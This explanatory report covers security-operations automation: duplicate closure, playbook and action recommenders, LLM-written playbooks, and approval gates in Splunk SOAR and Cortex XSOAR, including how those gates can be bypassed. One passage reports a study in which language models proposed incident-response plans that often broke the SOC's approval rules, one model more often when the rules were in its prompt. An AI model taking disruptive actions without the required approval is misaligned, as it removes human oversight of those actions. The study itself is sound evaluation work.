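If the search finds no similar incidents, that is not a reason to close the incident, just as an agent's empty log search is not. A sign-in unlike any from the past six months arguably deserves more attention than one that resembles fifty earlier sign-ins by employees on holiday.

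### Closing duplicates automatically

In the examples so far, an analyst decides what to do with each match. Palo Alto Networks' *Dedup* describes a playbook, Dedup - Generic v4, that can act on matches without an analyst. It runs DBotFindSimilarIncidents on the current incident, then links similar incidents, closes them, or does both. By default it only links them.

The playbook searches for duplicates among incidents that are still open, so it doesn't copy verdicts from old cases. By default, it searches at most 200 incidents from the past month. If the customer chooses to close duplicates, the playbook closes every similar incident that scores above the "CloseSimilar" threshold. This threshold has no default value, and the documentation uses 0.8 as an example.

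Incidents can be similar without being duplicates, which are repeat reports of the same event. Suppose someone tries a common password on seven accounts from one foreign address, and each attempt raises its own incident. Six attempts fail, but the one on the payroll account succeeds. The incidents might still score 0.95 against one another because they share an address and have nearly the same description.

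If the playbook then runs on one of the failed attempts with a threshold of 0.8, it closes the other six incidents, including the one for the successful sign-in. The incident that stays open records a failed login, which an analyst could reasonably dismiss. The default search also doesn't exclude incidents that an analyst is already investigating.

By default, the playbook compares both fields and indicators, and a high score on either appears to be enough to close an incident. A rare address in two incidents is good evidence that they involve the same attacker, but they could still have different victims, so the match justifies linking the incidents but not closing one of them.

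Linking is much safer because both incidents stay open, but the default settings are loose. The playbook keeps matches that score above 0.2, and the documentation gives no separate threshold for links. If the score were a plain average of two fields, two incidents that shared only a source address would score 0.5. The older text script described in Palo Alto Networks' *Automatic De-Duplication Using Scripts* was much stricter. Its default threshold for calling incidents duplicates was 98%, and the document's example looked back only 24 hours. Another older script, GetDuplicatesMl, also uses the time between incidents, which makes sense because reports of the same event usually arrive close together.

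A SOC that wants automatic closure can restore some of this caution by shortening the search window to a few hours and requiring an exact match on the account and the sign-in outcome. These settings would have kept all seven incidents apart unless two concerned the same account. Analysts can also compare a sample of the closed incidents with the incidents that triggered their closure. They can find the closed incidents by searching for "Closed by Dedup Playbook", which begins the default closing note. The note also gives the number of the triggering incident.

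## Suggesting a playbook or the next action

A list of similar incidents leaves the analyst to work out what to do next. Some systems suggest it directly, but vendors and researchers use the word "recommendation" for four different tasks:

| Task | Suggestion for the payroll incident | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an existing playbook | Run the account-compromise playbook | The playbook suits a different attack |
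| Choose the next step in an unfinished playbook | After the travel check, fetch the script | The step skips a check that should come first |
| Recommend one containment action | Isolate the laptop | The action disrupts a legitimate user |
| Write a new playbook | A workflow for a foreign sign-in followed by an unknown script | Nobody has ever run it |

Good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on the others. A tool that picks from a library can't help if the library has no suitable playbook, while a language model can write a playbook for any incident, even one that needs no response.

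### Counting past use in Splunk SOAR

Splunk SOAR has a Guidance tab that recommends playbooks, single actions and "mission experts", who are colleagues with experience of similar cases. According to Splunk's *View recommended playbooks, actions, and mission experts for resolving an event*, the recommendations are based on which playbooks and actions people ran on cases with the same label (a category such as "phishing") and who worked on those cases. Someone who often changes the status of such cases ranks as an expert, and someone with no recent activity ranks lower.

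Splunk presents this as a partial list of factors and gives no weights. It doesn't mention a learned model, and every listed factor is based on counts or dates. The list doesn't include whether a playbook worked, so one that analysts ran often could still rank first even if they regretted it every time.

Labels can also be very broad. Splunk offers a set of ready-made playbooks for incidents that come from risk scores in Enterprise Security, and they all use the label "risk_notable". The payroll incident and a ransomware infection would both have that label, so if suggestions depend mainly on the label, both would get much the same ones. A SOC could create narrower labels, but there would then be less history for each label to base suggestions on.

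The same set includes three workbooks, which are checklists divided into phases and tasks. One covers the steps from opening a case to reaching a verdict, another covers blocking and containment, and the last covers recovery, including undoing the containment. Tasks come with suggested playbooks, such as one under "Protect Assets and Users" for selecting the accounts and devices that need protection.

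A person chose these suggestions when writing the workbook, so they are the same for every case. They are less flexible than the Guidance tab, but they don't change when analysts pick up a bad habit.

There is no clear evidence that Cortex XSOAR has a learned playbook recommender. Palo Alto Networks' *What is a playbook* describes customers defining the logical flow themselves when they design a use case. XSOAR's similar-incident search can find an old case that resembles the payroll incident, but the analyst still has to open it and judge whether the same response fits.

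### Choosing a playbook by distance

Researchers have tried to replace the fixed link between alert type and playbook with a learned one. In 2021 Kraeva and Yakhyaeva proposed using metric learning to do this. According to Kremer and colleagues, the method uses a neural network to turn each alert into a point in space, and training moves the points until alerts handled by the same playbook are close together.

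A common formula for this kind of training, though not necessarily the one Kraeva and Yakhyaeva used, compares three alerts at a time:

*loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)*

*A* is an alert, *P* is another alert that the same playbook handled, and *N* is an alert that a different playbook handled. *d* is the distance between two points, and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose the payroll sign-in starts at a distance of 0.9 from an earlier account takeover and 0.7 from a malware alert, with a margin of 0.5. The loss is 0.7, so training adjusts the network. Once the distances are 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is zero and these three alerts cause no further change.

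When a new alert arrives, the system looks for playbooks that handled the most similar alerts. If no playbook fits, it notifies the analyst. This is an advantage over a fixed mapping and a popularity count, the latter of which always has a top entry to suggest, even when no playbook fits.

Kremer and colleagues consider the method better suited to investigation playbooks, which rarely change, than to response playbooks, which SOCs revise as attacks change. After a revision, the old training examples still point to a playbook that the SOC no longer wants. The training data can also distort what the neural network learns if a SOC runs one general playbook on everything. If the same address lookup handled both phishing emails and password guessing, for example, the network would place them close together.

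*AI4SOAR* (2024) applies a related technique, similarity learning, to Shuffle, an open-source SOAR platform. The paper demonstrates an automated response to one kind of attack, guessing passwords for SSH, a protocol for remote login. The demonstration shows that the software can connect an alert to a playbook, but not how often it would choose correctly among several plausible ones.

### Predicting the next step

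Kremer and colleagues built IC-SECURE in 2023 for analysts who face an alert that no playbook covers and have to write one. The analyst selects a step in the unfinished playbook, and the model ranks the modules (configured security tools) that could come next. It works from three lists of 16 numbers each:

- **The alert.** Splunk's standard format has 2,661 possible fields. The system records a 1 for each field that the alert contains and a 0 for the rest, then an autoencoder compresses the result.
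- **The current step.** The system merges all playbooks into one large graph and takes random walks through it. Modules that turn up near each other on these walks get similar numbers.
- **The unfinished playbook.** Another method summarises the structure of the graph so far, with or without the names of the modules in it.

A small neural network takes these 48 numbers as input and gives every module a score between 0 and 1. "End of playbook" also gets a score, so the model can suggest stopping.

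The alert list records which fields are present but not what they contain. A foreign sign-in by the payroll clerk fills in the same fields as one by the sales director who flies every week, so IC-SECURE can't distinguish between them. IC-SECURE uses only a small part of an alert's context, although Kremer and colleagues criticise rule-based mappings for ignoring it.

They tested the model on three small datasets. They wrote the playbooks themselves, using published ones as a reference, and matched them to alert rules by hand. The test removed connections from a finished playbook and checked whether the model could restore them. The ranges below cover the two versions of the model, with and without module names:

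| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rules | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Playbooks | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| Modules | 26 | 21 | 40 |
| First suggestion correct, popularity count | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| First suggestion correct, IC-SECURE | 79–80% | 69–75% | 61–63% |
| Correct modules in top three, popularity count | 81% | 67% | 71% |
| Correct modules in top three, IC-SECURE | 97% | 94–96% | 92% |

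The paper's abstract claims a precision above 0.8 for the first suggestion, while its results section gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8. The detailed results support the range, as only one of the six figures exceeds 0.8, at 0.802. The abstract's other claim, that the top three suggestions contain more than 92% of the correct modules, holds on all three datasets.

The popularity count does surprisingly well, even though it ignores the alert and always gives the same list. Its first choice is probably "end of playbook". Kremer and colleagues removed each connection outside the path to the current step with 50% probability. A step's only successor was therefore still in place about half the time, and in those cases the right answer was to add nothing. They don't report results for these cases separately. If IC-SECURE got all of them right on the third dataset, it put the right module first in only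 about 22% of the other cases.

The test is also easier than writing a playbook for a new kind of attack. The test alert rules were not in the training data, but their playbooks usually were, paired with other rules. In the second dataset, 60 rules share 12 playbooks, an average of at least five rules per playbook.

In a demonstration with an unseen alert about account discovery, the model ranked the correct modules higher once the analyst had built more of the playbook than when it had only a few steps. The model therefore helps least at the beginning, when an analyst with an unfamiliar alert most needs suggestions. A list of five suggestions could still save time in a playbook editor, where the analyst can dismiss a wrong one at a glance.

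### Recommending one containment action

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response chooses among three actions: containing a user account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* describes the process:

1. A random forest predicts an action for each alert, unlike the verdict model, which looks at whole incidents.
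2. The system drops predictions below a confidence threshold set for 90% precision.
3. Rules written by security experts pick out the account, device or virtual machine in the alert.
4. The system combines the remaining actions into one list for the incident.

For the payroll incident, the sign-in alert might lead to the suggestion "contain the account" and the script alert to "isolate the laptop", and the analyst would see both suggestions.

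The paper reports 99% precision and 62% recall, but the 62% is actually coverage, like the 41% for verdicts. Recall in the tests was also about 99%.

These scores are high partly because the task was easy. Microsoft trained and tested the model only on alerts for which a customer had taken one of the three actions, and stopping a virtual machine accounted for less than 1% of them, so the model was almost always choosing between an account and a device. In the 11 regions with data, always answering "contain the account" would have been right 74% of the time on average, and 90% in one region. The type of alert often indicates the right choice, since a suspicious sign-in involves an account and a suspicious script runs on a device. Microsoft's researchers also attribute the score to the task being relatively simple.

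Deciding whether to act at all is harder than choosing an action, and Microsoft's action model wasn't trained to do it. Analysts take no action on most alerts, but Microsoft left those alerts out of the training data. The model can assign high confidence to containing the account after a foreign sign-in, because that is the usual action, without any evidence about whether the employee is on holiday. The confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because it only measures confidence in which kind of action to take.

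In the published algorithm, the verdict and the action come from separate models, and neither uses the other's output. An incident could in principle be judged "real but harmless" and still come with advice to isolate a laptop. A claim of "99% precision" in a product description is best read as meaning that when a SOC contains something, the model usually identifies what, not that 99% of the recommended containments are necessary.

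As with the verdict model, Microsoft's data split may inflate the results. If one company contained the account after each of 500 alerts from the same rule, most of those alerts would be in the training data and about 100 in the test data. The model could predict the action for those 100 correctly by memorizing that company's usual response.

### Adding threat intelligence

The action model couldn't recommend blocking an address or dealing with a malicious email. TITAN, the threat-intelligence graph Microsoft added in 2025, covers part of that gap. According to Zeevi, its containment recommendations apply to single network addresses, address ranges, email senders and individual messages. If the foreign address in the payroll incident belonged to known attacker infrastructure, the analyst could get TITAN's advice to contain the address as well as the action model's advice on the account.

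TITAN bases its advice mainly on evidence that an address or sender is malicious, often from attacks on other organisations, whereas the action model relies mainly on what the customer's own analysts did before. TITAN's advice can therefore differ from the analysts' usual response, which is useful when that response is wrong.

But TITAN also treats entities as suspect because of their connections. An IP address may host one phishing site and two hundred ordinary ones, and blocking it cuts off all of them. Blocking a range affects even more sites. Zeevi gives no test results for the containment recommendations.

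### Learning from a rejected suggestion

When an analyst rejects a recommendation, the system gains information that past cases didn't contain. The patent application *Machine-Learning Based Approach for Dynamically Generating Incident-Specific Playbooks*, by Carsey, Jain and colleagues, proposes a SOAR platform that uses this information. The platform records the sequence of actions that analysts take on an incident and feeds it to a machine-learning model, which recommends a sequence when a similar incident arrives. If the analyst rejects the recommendation, the platform revises the sequence based on the analyst's input and stores it as a revised playbook for later incidents of that kind.

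Revising playbooks based on analysts' decisions would keep them up to date without a separate rewriting project, but it would also turn one person's decision about one case into the standard response. Suppose the platform recommends disabling a payroll account, and the analyst refuses because the employee has just confirmed by phone that she is abroad. If the revised playbook drops that step, the platform won't suggest it when an intruder signs in later.

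The analyst's reason determines what should change. If the reason is "she confirmed the trip", the playbook needs a new check before the step. If it is "this account runs the payment system", the playbook needs a different containment action. A SOC that adopted the idea would need to record the reason and have a second person review the revision before applying it to other cases. The application describes an invention, so it isn't evidence that the method works or that any product uses it.

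A Sumo Logic patent describes a system that also draws on past cases, using the incidents nearest to a new one to help generate its playbook. For some features, the distance depends on the symmetric difference, the number of items that appear in only one of two sets. The system also recommends a "parent" for the incident and adjusts its feature weights depending on whether the user accepts that parent or picks another. Rejection has a milder effect here, since one disagreement shifts the weights instead of rewriting a response.

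### Playbooks written by language models

The newest tools write the playbook from a description in ordinary language. An analyst might ask for "a playbook that checks travel records after a foreign sign-in and asks me before disabling the account". Several vendors now offer this:

- Splunk's *Use the Automation Builder Agent to build and understand playbooks* describes an agent that builds SOAR playbooks and explains existing or half-finished ones. It requires the cloud edition of SOAR, paired with Enterprise Security 8.6.0 or later.
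- Microsoft has a generator for its SIEM, Sentinel, that produces a playbook in the programming language Python, together with documentation and a flowchart.
- Google's *Accelerating SOAR* presents an assistant based on its Gemini models that turns requests into workflows in Google SecOps.

These tools address the difficulty of building a playbook by hand, which takes knowledge of both security and the platform's editor. The feature that explains playbooks may prove as useful as the one that writes them, since analysts often inherit playbooks whose authors have left.

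In *Get Early Access to AI Playbook Authoring*, an invitation to an early trial, the Splunk employee Astor promised "functional, tested" playbooks. A playbook can pass a technical test by running from start to finish without an error, yet still disable the account before checking the leave calendar or follow the "harmless" path when a lookup fails. A flowchart helps a reviewer find such mistakes, as long as the reviewer also confirms that the code matches it.

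Research systems go further and plan the response to a particular incident without an analyst's request. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that considers several candidate actions at each step and predicts where each would lead before choosing one. The paper reports better results than leading general-purpose models on every measure. Its tests indicate that the improvement comes from this lookahead and from in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt.

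The paper also argues that conventional playbooks depend on experts to set them up and contain generic actions that non-experts struggle to interpret. The actions it proposes are more specific to the incident and therefore easier to carry out, but they can still be wrong.

### Plans for 200 real incidents

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a response plan for each of 200 closed incidents from the SOAR platform of a financial-sector SOC. The models could choose from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address and restore a host. They could propose actions but not carry them out.

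Each model wrote two response plans for every incident, one with the SOC's policy rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. Ordinary software then checked the plans against the rules. A plan broke a rule if, for example, it included isolating or restoring a host without evidence of approval.

| Plans that broke a rule | Without the rules in the prompt | With the rules in the prompt |
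|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

Adding the rules helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. The pattern held in three repeat runs, with rates between 87.0% and 87.5%. One possible reason is that a rule about restoring hosts also makes the model more likely to suggest restoring one. Both models now have newer successors, so the percentages may be out of date. A SOC should probably still check the plan itself, because a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the plan follows it.

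Every plan used only actions from the list of five, but a model can keep to a fixed list and still choose poorly from it.

The checking software removed 466 actions from the 800 plans, and Barbieri and colleagues stress that it never removed an action that the analysts had also taken. That result follows almost entirely from how they defined approval. They had no approval logs, so they treated an isolation as approved if the analysts' recorded tasks included one. The software removed 35 isolations, which is also the number that the models proposed in incidents where the analysts hadn't isolated anything. The other 431 removals were restorations, which the analysts didn't record in any of the 200 incidents.

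For the same reason, the analysts' own plans broke no rules. Their score of zero doesn't show that they always obtained approval.

### Three actions for almost everything

Barbieri and colleagues also found that the models each proposed between 74% and 81% of the analysts' actions. The largest gap was in resetting administrator credentials, which analysts recorded in 191 of the 200 incidents but the models left out of about two-thirds of the corresponding plans.

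It isn't clear that the models were wrong. According to their records, the analysts collected evidence in all 200 incidents, isolated a host in 191 and reset credentials in 191. The incidents ranged from malware to policy violations and from low to critical severity, so it would be odd if nearly all of them needed the same response. The analysts may well have followed a standard checklist regardless of the incident.

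Software that always recommended those three actions, without reading the incident, would have matched 100% of the analysts' actions. Only 18 of its 600 recommendations would have been actions the analysts didn't record. A SOC would learn nothing from this software, but by this measure the software would have beaten both language models.

A model that suggests restoring an infected machine may, however, be describing a real step that the records leave out. The machine normally has to go back into service at some point, and the IT department may do that work outside the SOAR platform. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' tasks are a reference for comparison, not a ground truth.

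### Copying past practice

Nearly every system in this section is trained on a SOC's past responses or evaluated against them. Agreement with past responses is easy to calculate, but it rewards a model for repeating the SOC's mistakes. Suppose a SOC responded to 100 stolen passwords by isolating each victim's laptop, which doesn't stop an intruder who signs in from another device. A model that recommends isolation would score 100%, and one that recommends disabling the account would score zero.

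The records rarely reveal such mistakes because they contain only the response the analyst chose. If the analyst disables the payroll account, the suspicious sign-ins stop, whether they came from an intruder or from the employee on holiday. In both cases the records show an alert, a containment and no further suspicious sign-ins, which looks like success. They don't show what would have happened if the analyst had called the employee first.

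Recommendations can also reinforce themselves. Suppose analysts have run playbook A on 60 sign-in incidents and playbook B on 40, so a system that recommends the most-used playbook suggests A. In the next 100 incidents, analysts follow the recommendation half the time and choose between A and B in the same 60/40 proportion as before the other half. They run A 80 times and B 20 times, which raises A's overall share from 60% to 70%. The recommendation now looks better supported, even though there is no new evidence about which playbook works.

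The playbooks themselves don't provide an independent standard, because a model that reproduces one perfectly also reproduces any flaws in it. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues noted in *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022) that playbooks were common in the industry but that nobody had tested their effectiveness empirically. Tsirakis, Fysarakis and colleagues summarise in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) later work on 1,217 playbooks, which found that organisations define and adapt them in ambiguous ways.

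One alternative is to learn from simulated attacks, where researchers can try different responses and see which one stops the intruder. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) points out that earlier methods of this kind need a perfect simulator of how the system reacts to attacks and defences, and that the resulting strategies cover only a narrow set of attacks and responses. For example, if the simulator left out the monthly payment file, isolating the payroll laptop would seem to cause no disruption.

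A SOC can get some evidence about its real responses with less effort. Splunk's recovery workbook already suggests a playbook for undoing containments. If analysts recorded why they ran it, the SOC could separate containments lifted because the malware had been removed from those lifted because the suspicious activity was the employee's own, and count how often each containment action was unnecessary. To find responses that were too weak, it could check whether the same account or device appeared in a new incident within a few weeks. An experienced analyst could also review a sample of old cases with the original response hidden and write down what the response should have been. A recommender's agreement with those answers would be better evidence of its quality than its agreement with the case history, especially in cases where the answers and the history differ.

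## How platforms pause a playbook for approval

When a playbook or a recommendation calls for isolating a payroll laptop, an approval gate can hold that step until a person decides. The gate's builder chooses what triggers it, who receives the request, what that person sees and which answers they can give. The builder also has to set a deadline, decide what happens if nobody answers, and make sure the platform records the decision.

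An approval gate can be a step in a playbook, in which case it applies only to that playbook. It can also be a rule on the connection to a security tool, in which case it applies to everyone and everything that uses the connection. The Cortex XSOAR gates described here are playbook steps, while Splunk SOAR offers both kinds.

### Questions in Cortex XSOAR

XSOAR playbooks branch at conditional tasks. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Create a conditional task*, XSOAR can evaluate some of these automatically, for example by checking whether an account's owner is on a VIP list. A manual task waits for a person to complete it, and an "Ask" task sends someone a single question.

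The builder of a manual task can name an owner, write instructions, and set a deadline and a reminder. The builder can also restrict the task to its owner, though the platform's default administrator can still complete it unless configured otherwise. This exception keeps the playbook from getting stuck when the owner is unavailable, but it also lets one more account approve the action.

An Ask task can reach people by email, through a link or inside the incident. If several people receive the question, XSOAR uses the first answer and ignores the rest, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Create a communication task*. For example, if the question is whether to take a laptop offline, and a junior analyst clicks "Yes" a minute before a senior colleague clicks "No", the playbook takes the laptop offline.

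The builder writes the possible answers and gives each one a path through the playbook. One of the company's examples offers "Yes", "No" and "Not sure" but builds paths only for the first two. An analyst asked whether to isolate a payroll laptop may reasonably answer "Not sure", so that answer needs a path too, such as a second question to a senior analyst.

XSOAR saves the question and the first response in the incident's data, where it also displays a separate link for each possible answer. Logging in before answering is optional, and if it isn't required, anyone with a "Yes" link could presumably approve the action. The builder can also mark a task's result as evidence, which analysts can see in the incident's "War Room", according to Palo Alto Networks' *Playbook Task Field Reference*.

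### The Cortex XDR incident playbook

Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR incident handling v3* describes a ready-made playbook that pauses for an analyst's decision. The playbook handles each alert in an incident according to its type, looks up the addresses and files involved, searches for related ones, and calculates a severity. Based on that severity, it lets the analyst choose between remediation and closing the investigation as a false positive.

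The written description doesn't specify which severities trigger this choice or what happens at the others, so a SOC has to check the workflow itself. The severity also depends on lists the customer maintains. By default, the only critical users are "admin" and "administrator", and the list of critical devices is empty, so the payroll employee and her laptop don't count as critical until someone adds them.

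The two choices also don't cover activity that is real but harmless. If IT installed the strange script to fix a problem, the analyst can only close the case as a false positive.

By default, the playbook waits for a person before remediation ("AutoRemediation" is off), but it blocks the addresses and files it receives without asking anyone ("AutoBlockIndicators" is on). A manager who checks only "AutoRemediation" could wrongly conclude that nothing changes without approval.

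### Prompts and approvers in Splunk SOAR

In Splunk, a playbook builder can add a prompt that pauses the playbook to ask for a response. The builder writes a message, adds questions, chooses a user or role to receive the prompt, and sets a time limit in minutes. If the prompt goes to a group, the playbook resumes when the first person approves it.

According to Splunk, the recipient of a prompt in Enterprise Security sees the deadline, the playbook's name, the message and any questions. The recipient can answer the prompt or reassign it to a colleague, giving a reason, and the platform then updates the prompt's status and response. Only a prompt's owner can view it, so a colleague on the night shift can't answer one sent to somebody else.

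One option sends the approval prompt to whoever started the playbook. If an alert started it, the prompt fails because there is no one to receive it. An alert starts the payroll playbook, so its builder should send the prompt to a role such as "on-call analyst" instead.

A playbook can also send prompts to people who don't use Splunk SOAR. For example, it can message a network engineer on Slack every 10 minutes until they reply. Splunk warns against using such prompts for sensitive actions, like quarantining a computer, unless the recipient has to log in. When a login is required, the playbook can retrieve the email address of the person who answered.

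Splunk's second kind of gate applies to an "asset", which is a configured connection to one tool, such as a particular firewall. According to Splunk, administrators can assign one or more approvers to an asset. Actions that only read information still run immediately. An action that changes something waits for a set number of approvals, and a single denial stops it permanently.

If too few primary approvers respond in time and nobody denies the request, it moves to secondary approvers and then to executive approvers, with a new time limit at each level. If the executives don't respond either, the request expires and the action doesn't run.

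Approvers can delegate their votes, but this rarely speeds up an urgent decision. Suppose isolating the laptop needs two of three approvers: Ana, Ben and Carla. Ana approves, and Ben delegates to Farid and Grace, who must both approve for Ben's vote to count. If Farid then delegates to Hana and Ivan, Ben's vote depends on Grace, Hana and Ivan, and any of them can veto the action. All three must respond in the time that was left when Ben delegated. Carla could still cast the second vote herself.

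### The payroll gate, step by step

A gate for the payroll incident might work like this:

1. The two alerts start the playbook, which looks up the address, the employee's travel and the script without needing approval.
2. If the findings point to an attack, the playbook ends the account's open sessions. A legitimate user only has to sign in again.
3. The playbook asks the on-call analyst whether to isolate the laptop. The message gives the findings, the laptop's owner, the date of the next payment file and instructions for reconnecting the device.
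4. The analyst answers "isolate", "don't isolate" or "not sure". The third answer sends the question to a senior analyst.
5. After 15 minutes without an answer, the playbook contacts a second person. After another 15 minutes, it follows a timeout rule that the SOC chose in advance.
6. The playbook records the question, the evidence in the message, the answer, who gave it and when, and whether the isolation worked.

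Ending the sessions doesn't change the password, so an intruder who knows it can sign in again. A Splunk prompt can hold several questions, so step 3 could also include one about disabling the account. An XSOAR Ask task holds only one, so that question would need a second task.

The 15-minute limit is also awkward in XSOAR because the deadline for an Ask task is set in hours, days or weeks, although a manual task accepts minutes.

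In Splunk SOAR, step 2 runs unattended only if the identity system's asset has no approvers. An asset's approvers must approve every action that changes something through it, which includes both disabling accounts and ending sessions. To require approval only for disabling accounts, the builder can add a prompt before that action, or set up two assets for the same identity system and assign approvers to only one.

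### When nobody answers at 3 a.m.

If the question about the laptop goes out at 3 a.m., nobody may be awake to answer it. XSOAR lets the builder of an Ask task choose whether a missing reply counts as "Yes" or "No". In one of Palo Alto Networks' examples, XSOAR repeats the question every hour for six hours and then, if nobody has answered, follows the "Yes" path.

An unanswered asset approval in Splunk always ends in no action, but the wait depends on the case's severity. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* lists default limits of 60 minutes for high severity, 720 for medium and 1,440 for low. With three levels of approvers, the total wait triples. The table assumes that the case opens at 3 a.m. and that the asset has approvers at every level.

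| Gate | When the wait ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XSOAR, six hours, silence means "Yes" | 9 a.m. | Laptop isolated |
| XSOAR, six hours, silence means "No" | 9 a.m. | Laptop stays online |
| Splunk approvers, high severity | 6 a.m. | Laptop stays online |
| Splunk approvers, medium severity | 3 p.m. the next day | Laptop stays online |

Isolating a laptop when no analyst answers could cut off a healthy machine on the day it has to send the payment file. It also lets anyone who can set off the right alerts at night take a device offline while no analyst is there to notice. With a six-hour wait, an intruder has the laptop until 9 a.m., and the isolation then takes effect just as the payroll office starts work. If the SOC trusts the evidence enough to isolate a device without an analyst's answer, it should wait only minutes.

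Doing nothing avoids that disruption but gives the intruder the rest of the night to act. The script on the laptop can keep running even after the playbook has ended the account's sessions. At medium severity, the default limits could leave the laptop online for 36 hours while the request moves between people who haven't seen it.

An unanswered approval request also shouldn't be recorded as a refusal. After a refusal, the playbook at the start of the report records the outcome and ends the run. If it does the same after a timeout, an attack that nobody looked at will look the same in the records as one that an analyst considered and dismissed. A separate path for timeouts could keep the incident open and phone someone.

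In Splunk, whoever builds the playbook decides what happens when nobody answers an approval prompt. Recipients have 30 minutes to respond by default, according to Splunk's *Playbook automation API*, a reference for the legacy version 4.10. After that, the prompt returns a "failed" status and the playbook continues with its next piece of code, which may or may not check that status. *Creating a Playbook with Approval Links and Timeout Handling* (f3rz, 2025) explains how a playbook on Google's platform can also continue after an approval step fails because nobody responded.

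In Splunk's reference, the status "success" means only that someone answered. In the sample output, a person replies "maybe" to a question about blocking addresses at the firewall, and the status is "success". A playbook that checked only the status would block the addresses even after a "no".

PistolShrimp reports on Splunk's user forum, in *Bulk Resolution for Playbook Prompts?*, that closing many related events at once leaves their playbooks waiting for an answer. If an analyst approves one of these prompts the next morning, the playbook could isolate the laptop for a case that the SOC has already closed.

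### Undoing a containment

If the isolation turns out to be a mistake, an undo playbook can reconnect the laptop. Splunk supplies one that collects a case's contained devices and accounts and sends them to other playbooks tagged "undo_containment". Those playbooks reverse the containment, so the SOC needs one for its endpoint tool and another for its identity system. It should test both before relying on them.

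In XSOAR, Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR* playbook for closing false positives includes a sub-playbook that releases an isolated device. The *Cortex XDR Malware* playbook has separate settings for automatic isolation and automatic release, both off by default. If a SOC turns on only automatic isolation, a laptop that the playbook isolates by mistake may stay offline until someone releases it manually.

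Undo playbooks reverse a change to a setting but not its consequences. Reconnecting the laptop doesn't help if the bank's deadline for the payment file has passed. The employee can start a new session, but she may have lost unsaved work in the old one. Isolation can also alert an intruder that the SOC has noticed. Other responses destroy data. Shutting down a computer erases its memory, which investigators may need, and deleting a file is permanent if no copy exists.

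Undoing containment can be risky too. Suppose the employee confirms that she is abroad, and an analyst reconnects the laptop without finding out where the script came from. If the script was malicious, it can contact its operator again. The undo step may therefore need its own approval gate.

### Ways around the gate

A prompt in one playbook doesn't stop other playbooks from taking the same action. The Splunk package with the undo playbook also includes one playbook that prompts an analyst to choose which devices and accounts to contain, and another that contains them automatically. If both run on the payroll incident, the second can isolate the laptop while the first is still waiting for an answer. According to Splunk, starting an investigation in Enterprise Security runs every active playbook for that type of investigation, so the second can run without anyone choosing it.

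In XSOAR, someone can remove an approval gate by turning on the "AutoRemediation" input. Customers have to detach or copy a ready-made playbook before they edit its steps, but not before they change its inputs, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Customize the Malware Investigation Response Incident Handler Playbook*. The change leaves the playbook's steps as they were, so a reviewer who looks only for edited playbooks will miss it.

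A timer can also complete a task meant to wait for a person. Palo Alto Networks' *CompleteTaskOnTimerBreach* describes a script that completes every task tagged "timerbreach" when a deadline passes. The tag is useful for routine paperwork, but on an approval task it lets the task complete without anyone approving it.

A SOC may also be running a different playbook than it expects. Palo Alto Networks' *Playbook of the Week* (2023) introduced Cortex XDR Lite as the default playbook in the company's package for XDR incidents. The company's *Cortex XDR Lite* explains that this playbook determines the verdict itself. A SOC that relies on the analyst's choice in incident handling v3 should confirm that its incidents go through v3.

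Splunk's asset approvals are harder to avoid because they apply to every playbook that uses the asset. But an administrator can bypass them by creating a second asset for the same tool without approvers, since Splunk runs actions on such an asset immediately. An optional setting called "Automatic self-approval" lets an action run without review by a second person if the user who starts it is allowed to approve it.

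Connecting a new asset can widen the reach of an existing playbook. In the legacy version, a playbook that doesn't name an asset runs its action on every asset that supports that action. In Splunk's example, a playbook blocks IP addresses at a firewall. If the SOC later connects a directory server that also accepts the "block IP" action, the playbook starts blocking addresses there too. Splunk recommends assigning approvers to assets as one protection.

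The permissions of automation accounts matter as much as the playbooks. An asset usually stores a login for the outside tool, and playbooks that use the asset can do whatever that login allows. In the payroll example, the SOC might create an asset without approvers just for ending sessions. If its login has full administrator rights, another playbook could use the same asset to disable accounts without approval. The SOC can prevent this by giving the asset a login that can only end sessions, so the identity system rejects any other request.

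If an asset has approvers, Splunk SOAR can require an approver to enter the tool's login details when approving an action, instead of storing them, so a playbook can't complete the action until then. If several people have to approve, the platform uses the details from whoever casts the deciding vote.

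## Which actions should wait for approval

SOCs should decide whether a response needs approval by how much disruption it would cause, and treat an alert's severity as a reason to act quickly. They can easily confuse the two because the most severe alerts often lead to the most disruptive responses. Suppose the script on the payroll laptop is ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The alert is very severe, but isolating the laptop stops only one person's work, so the playbook should do it immediately. Suppose instead that the SIEM raises a medium-severity alert about an unusual login on the server that runs the company's online shop. Isolating that server stops all sales, so somebody should check the evidence first.

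If a SOC requires approval only for critical alerts, ransomware can keep encrypting files while the response waits for approval, and a response to a less severe alert can take an online shop offline before anyone has looked at the alert. Approval should instead depend on the action and on the machine or account involved.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

The harm from a wrong action depends on how badly it disrupts people's work, how many people it reaches and whether the SOC can reverse it. On that basis, a SOC might start with these defaults:

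| Action | If it is wrong | Undoing it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an address | Nobody notices | Nothing to undo | Act at once |
| End a user's sessions | One person signs in again | Unsaved work may be gone | Act at once |
| Quarantine one email | One message arrives late | Release the message | Act at once |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | One person can't work | Reconnect it | Act at once on good evidence |
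| Disable an ordinary account | One person loses access to every system | Enable it again | Act at once on strong evidence |
| Block an address for the whole company | Everyone loses every site at that address | Remove the block | Block for an hour and ask |
| Disable an administrator | IT may lose control of key systems | Another administrator has to enable it | Ask |
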